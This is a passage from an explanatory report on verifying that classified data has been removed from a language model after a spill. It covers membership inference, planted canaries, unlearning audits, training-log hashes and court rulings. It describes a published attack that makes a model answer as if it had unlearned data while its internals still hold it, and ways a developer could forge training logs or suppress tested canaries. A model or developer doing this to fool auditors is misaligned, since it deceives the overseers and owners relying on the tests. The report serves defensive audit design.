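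## What would prove that the data is gone

Whichever remedy a developer chooses, the information owner will want someone else to check it. An inspector can confirm that a drive was destroyed by examining the pieces and the certificate, but cannot easily tell from looking at a model's 70 billion weights whether they still hold the Secret report.

*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, describes three parties: the data owner, the model developer and an auditor. After a spill, the auditor would usually need a clearance to know what to search for. The auditor can study how the model behaves, examine its weights, or check records of how the developer produced them.

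### Membership inference and its error rate

Membership inference, the test for whether a text was in the training data, usually relies on models having a lower loss on text they trained on. But some text is easy to predict anyway, so a low loss is weak evidence by itself. The strongest tests correct for this with reference models that the tester trains on similar data, some of them with the text and some without.

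Suppose the reference models that trained on the report have an average loss of 2.35 on it, those that did not average 2.40, and losses in both groups typically vary by about 0.10 around the group's average. If the model under test has a loss of 2.30, that result is only about 1.5 times as likely for a model that trained on the report as for one that did not.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues pretrained more than 4,000 models, with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, to see how well tests can tell whether a text was in the training data (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025). Their score is the chance that a test ranks a text from the training data above one from outside it, so 0.5 is guessing. With 128 reference models and one pass through the data, scores ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 and did not rise or fall steadily with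 model size. Repetition made the test more accurate. When a model with 44 million weights was trained twice on half the data, the score rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

The largest model scored only 0.553, even though the researchers knew exactly what it had trained on. A score near 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that unlearning worked, because a model that still retains the data could score nearly the same.

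Membership inference also doesn't measure how much an adversary could recover. Hayes and colleagues ran the test on one model, using a pool of texts of which half were training data, and took the 1,000 texts ranked most likely to be training data. Of these, 713 were. But extracting even the easiest of the 713 would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success.

For the model in the worked example, training 128 reference models would cost about $1.9 billion, at $15 million each. About half of them would be trained without the report, so the developer could release one of those instead.

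Zhang, Das and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) that these tests can't prove a company trained its model on a particular text. A convincing test needs a known false positive rate, which is the chance that it would flag a model that never trained on the text. To measure that rate, someone would have to train the same model without the text. This is too expensive for a large model, and an outsider usually doesn't have the rest of the training data.

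Researchers have tried easier substitutes. One is to run the test on text written after the model's training ended, but that text may score as unfamiliar just because it mentions newer events. Another is to compare a published text with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked Harry Potter's name at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. "Harry Potter" would still score as more familiar on a model that had never trained on the books, because the model had trained on reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles. In the same way, the Secret report could score as familiar because newspapers had quoted it.

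*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that membership inference tests often misclassify close neighbors of a training example as training examples. A developer accused in court could discredit such a test by showing how often it makes this error.

Both papers are about data owners who want to prove that someone used their data, but in the worked example nobody disputes that the developer trained on the report. The missing error rate still matters there, because an auditor testing an unlearned model has to know how a model trained without the report would score, and the developer chose unlearning to avoid training one.

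### Random codes planted in documents

Zhang and colleagues do accept some kinds of evidence, such as long passages that a tester extracts word for word. They also accept random canaries that the owner planted in a document before anyone could copy it. An agency could give every classified report its own random nine-digit code. If a report leaked into a model, a tester could calculate the model's loss on all billion possible codes, or on a large sample, and see where the real one ranked. A model that had never trained on the code would have no reason to prefer it, so

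false positive rate ≤ *k* / *N*

where *N* is the number of possible codes and *k* is the lowest rank that the tester counts as a detection. If only the top 10 ranks count, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 100 million. The tester needs only the code, so the agency wouldn't have to circulate the report.

The formula works only if the owner chose the code at random and the code appears nowhere else in the training data. The radar station has 15,456 possible maintenance schedules, but officials probably chose convenient hours, which a model might guess without having seen the schedule. If the real schedule ranked first, the chance of a false alarm could therefore be much higher than 1 in 15,456.

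A canary, a unique code planted in a sensitive report, is better at showing that a model retained data than that it did not. The model may have lost the code but kept a schedule from the same report, or it may never have seen the code because someone left it out when retyping the report. A developer that knows which code the agency will test could also suppress that code alone, so the agency would do better to plant several and not announce which ones it will check.

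### Auditing the unlearning method

A yes-or-no test is a poor fit for a model that has partly unlearned something. *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring each training example from 0 to 1. A score of 1 means the model still responds to the example as a model that had fitted it would, and 0 means it responds only as its general abilities would predict. The method compares the unlearned model with the original and with at least one model that never trained on the example. When the researchers applied it to recent approximate unlearning methods, they found both incomplete removal and damage to examples that should have stayed. A developer might be able to use a model from before the leak as the one that never trained on the example, but differences between it and the newer model could distort the score.

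Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, test an unlearning method rather than a single model. In each run, the auditor adds a random half of a set of candidate batches to the training data, trains a model and uses the method to remove them. The auditor then guesses from the finished model which batches were added. If unlearning is perfect, about half the guesses will be right. A higher success rate sets a minimum for ε, the number that limits how far an unlearned model may differ from a retrained one.

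Methods with a mathematical guarantee did well, including one that returns to an earlier checkpoint and continues training on the retained data. Methods without a guarantee, such as gradient ascent, often had a minimum ε above 50. An ε of 50 is almost no limit, because it allows some outcomes to be 5 × 10^21 times as likely after unlearning as after retraining.

Such audits could play the role for unlearning that engineering knowledge plays for drives. A standards body might approve an unlearning method after many audits, and an inspector would then only have to confirm that the developer ran it correctly. But Sarmasarkar and colleagues used small photographs and Shakespeare's text, and repeating the experiment on a model with 70 billion weights would mean training that model many times. The audit can also expose a bad method but can't prove that a method works, because a better auditor might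 still tell the halves apart after the first one fails.

Auditors also need access to the model's internals. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, built an attack that makes a model answer as if it had unlearned the data, while its internal representations stay as they were. The attack succeeded against answer-based tests about 97 percent of the time. They propose comparing the activations of the original and unlearned models instead.

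### What 10,000 attempts without a leak prove

Failed attempts at extraction set an upper limit on *q*, the chance of a leak on each attempt. After *n* attempts, the limit at 95 percent confidence is the value of *q* at which testers would still have a 5 percent chance of seeing no leak:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 10,000 attempts, the upper limit on the leak rate is about 0.0003. At that rate, a million attempts by users would produce about 300 leaks. The true rate could be far lower or even zero, but the test can't show that.

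| Attempts without a leak | Highest plausible leak rate | Leaks in a million attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

An information owner can also work backward from a tolerable risk. Suppose the owner expects users to ask 50,000 questions about the radar station and wants at most 0.01 expected leaks. The leak rate must then be at most 1 in 5 million, and testers would need about 15 million attempts without a leak to show this.

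The limit applies only to attempts like those in the test, so it doesn't cover fine-tuning or other attacks on the weights. The calculation also assumes that testers recognize every leak. If they miss half, perhaps because the model paraphrases the data, the limit for 10,000 attempts doubles to 0.0006.

### The same weights from different data

Examining the weights cannot show whether the data is gone either. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that training with and without a given example can lead to the same weights, because each update depends only on the average slope over a batch. For a single weight, two examples with slopes of 0.03 and 0.01 average 0.02, and so do two with slopes of 0.025 and 0.015. Matching the average for every weight at once is much harder, but the researchers found substitute batches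 that came close.

A dishonest developer could use this to fake unlearning without changing the model. In the log of its original training run, it would replace each batch that contained the report with one that gives nearly the same update. The log would then describe a run that never used the report but ended with the same weights. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer's only auditable claim is that it followed a particular procedure, and that outsiders must be able to examine that procedure.

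A clean log should never outweigh a successful extraction. If a model recites the report, it is dangerous whatever the log contains.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, doubt that anyone can yet forge a log well enough to fool an auditor. Rerunning a training step gives a slightly different result from the original because computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add them. The researchers measured these differences and found that existing forgeries produced errors often several orders of magnitude larger, so an auditor could easily spot them. Better forgeries may be possible. In the worked example, the report makes up only one eight-hundredth of each affected batch, so replacing it would change the update much less than replacing the whole batch. Nobody appears to have tested such a case.

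### Training logs, hashes and proofs of training data

For auditors to check the procedure, developers have to keep the right records during training. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposes using hashes, which are short fingerprints that change completely if anyone alters the data. The developer hashes the training data and the details of each step, combines the hashes repeatedly until only one remains, and signs it. If an auditor receives that hash before any dispute arises, the developer can't later replace a batch in the log without the auditor noticing.

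The paper claims that giving false information about the data is then impossible, because the records fully determine the result of training. In practice, even an honest rerun doesn't match exactly because of hardware differences, so the auditor has to tolerate small discrepancies.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed a fuller audit for this situation. The developer gives the auditor its training data, code and checkpoints, and the auditor makes several checks:

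- The developer must derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one document changes both, so the developer can't design a false dataset to fit weights it already has.
- Models briefly remember best what they have just trained on. Each checkpoint should therefore have an unusually low loss on the data that came immediately before it.
- The auditor retrains suspicious stretches between checkpoints and compares the results with the developer's.

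The first two checks take about 1.3 percent as much computation as the training run. In experiments, mostly with a model of 124 million weights, the audit detected attempts to splice two training runs together or invent checkpoints between them. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't detect small additions of data.

The Secret report is such a small part of the training data that an audit could easily miss it. Suppose the developer retrained from scratch but left all three copies in without saying so. With a checkpoint every 5,000 steps, the run has 188 stretches, and at most three contain a copy. An auditor who retrained 10 stretches at random would spend about $0.8 million and have only a 15 percent chance of picking one with a copy. Even if they picked one, the report's effect might be too small to distinguish from rounding errors.

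The records are more useful when the developer is honest but may have overlooked something. Hashes can show that the auditor has the same dataset the developer used, and a cleared auditor can then search it for copies, excerpts and summaries of the report. The auditor needs the data itself because a hash of the report would match only exact copies. A developer that resumes from the checkpoint at step 235,000 could use a signed hash from the day it was saved to show that the checkpoint existed before the report entered training.

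Developers may not want to show an auditor their data or weights. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes a system that uses such proofs to show that a developer trained a model as claimed, carried out the unlearning and no longer has a given example in its dataset. If that example is a classified report, the proof would not cover a summary of the report, which would count as a different example.

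These proofs are not ready for large models. *ZK-APEX* (2025) calls proofs of full retraining impractical and warns that a developer could defeat them with substitute batches like those in Thudi and colleagues' attack. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes defenses against two published ways of finding such batches. *ZKPROV* (2025) links a language model to an approved dataset without proving every training step, which makes it more practical but means its guarantee covers less of the training process.

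### Standards from privacy and copyright law

Authorities outside defense have already had to decide whether a model contains particular data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) helps national regulators apply the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, consistently. Ireland's regulator asked it whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB answered that it does not, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in the model's parameters. It said regulators must judge each case separately.

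The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining such data through queries, is "insignificant". Regulators must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else, which resembles NIST's idea of a given level of effort. The EDPB sets no numerical limit but expects developers to document their evidence, including how well the model resists known attacks.

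The EDPB considers that if a company trains a model unlawfully and then makes it anonymous, the earlier violation should not affect the model's later use. This is much more lenient than the FTC's orders, which applied regardless of what the models had retained.

Two courts reached opposite results a week apart. In London, the photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. On November 4, 2025, the High Court rejected Getty's claim that the model was itself an infringing copy. Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025) quotes the judge's finding that the final weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy". Getty had dropped a key claim, about the training itself, because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal.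 Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* covers the appeal, which went to the Court of Appeal in 2026. As of early December, no ruling appears to be public.

On November 11, 2025, Munich Regional Court I ruled against OpenAI in a case over song lyrics brought by GEMA, a German society that manages music rights. The court held that memorizing the lyrics in the model and showing them to users were both acts of reproduction, according to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the probabilities of the memorized tokens were often close to 100 percent. The court accepted that developers can't easily remove training data from a model but still made them responsible for preventing further infringement, according to Bird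 & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. The legal tracker entry *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at Munich's Higher Regional Court.

The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the facts were different. The Munich court was convinced that OpenAI's models could reproduce the lyrics. Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its (secondary) copyright infringement claims* explains that Getty lost because Stable Diffusion did not store or reproduce Getty's works. Both can happen in the same model. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, had memorized nearly all of one novel and almost nothing of another.

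None of these decisions binds a US agency handling classified data. The EDPB advises European regulators about personal data, and a radar station's maintenance schedule is not personal data. The two courts applied German and British copyright law, and higher courts may overturn their rulings. A model might also pass a copyright test but still disclose the secret by paraphrasing the schedule. An agency could borrow the EDPB's standard, but it would have to count a foreign intelligence service's methods among the means "reasonably likely to be used".

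### Who accepts the remaining risk

Because no test or record removes all doubt, someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For a US government system, that person is the authorizing official, a senior official who approves the system's operation and takes responsibility for its risks. But after a spill, under Instruction 1001, the information owner and the head of the affected agency assess the risk together. The authorizing official also has no power to declassify the report.

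A public chatbot from a developer with no government contract has no authorizing official. The developer's managers would have to decide whether to keep the chatbot online, probably without being allowed to read the report.

An authorizing official should first have the information owner specify what kind of attack the remedy must withstand. The official should also require more than the developer's assurance, which is mostly what the FTC accepted. The table lists what to ask for under each remedy.

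| Remedy | Evidence to ask for | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying the model | A list of every copy, and certificates from someone who witnessed the destruction | Copies missing from the list |
| Retraining | Signed hashes of the data and checkpoints, a cleared auditor's search of the data, and reruns of some stretches of training | Summaries or translations that the search missed, and surviving copies of the old model |
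| Unlearning | Extraction tests from before and after, attacks that include fine-tuning and compression, and audits of the method on smaller models | Attacks that nobody has tried |
| Raising the classification | Lists of approved machines and users, query logs, and a sample of answers that cleared staff have reviewed | Disclosure to cleared users who have no need to know |
| Deleting a removable part | Records of which data trained which part, proof that the operator deleted the part or destroyed its key, and extraction tests on what is left | Documents with the wrong label, and indirect effects on the shared weights |
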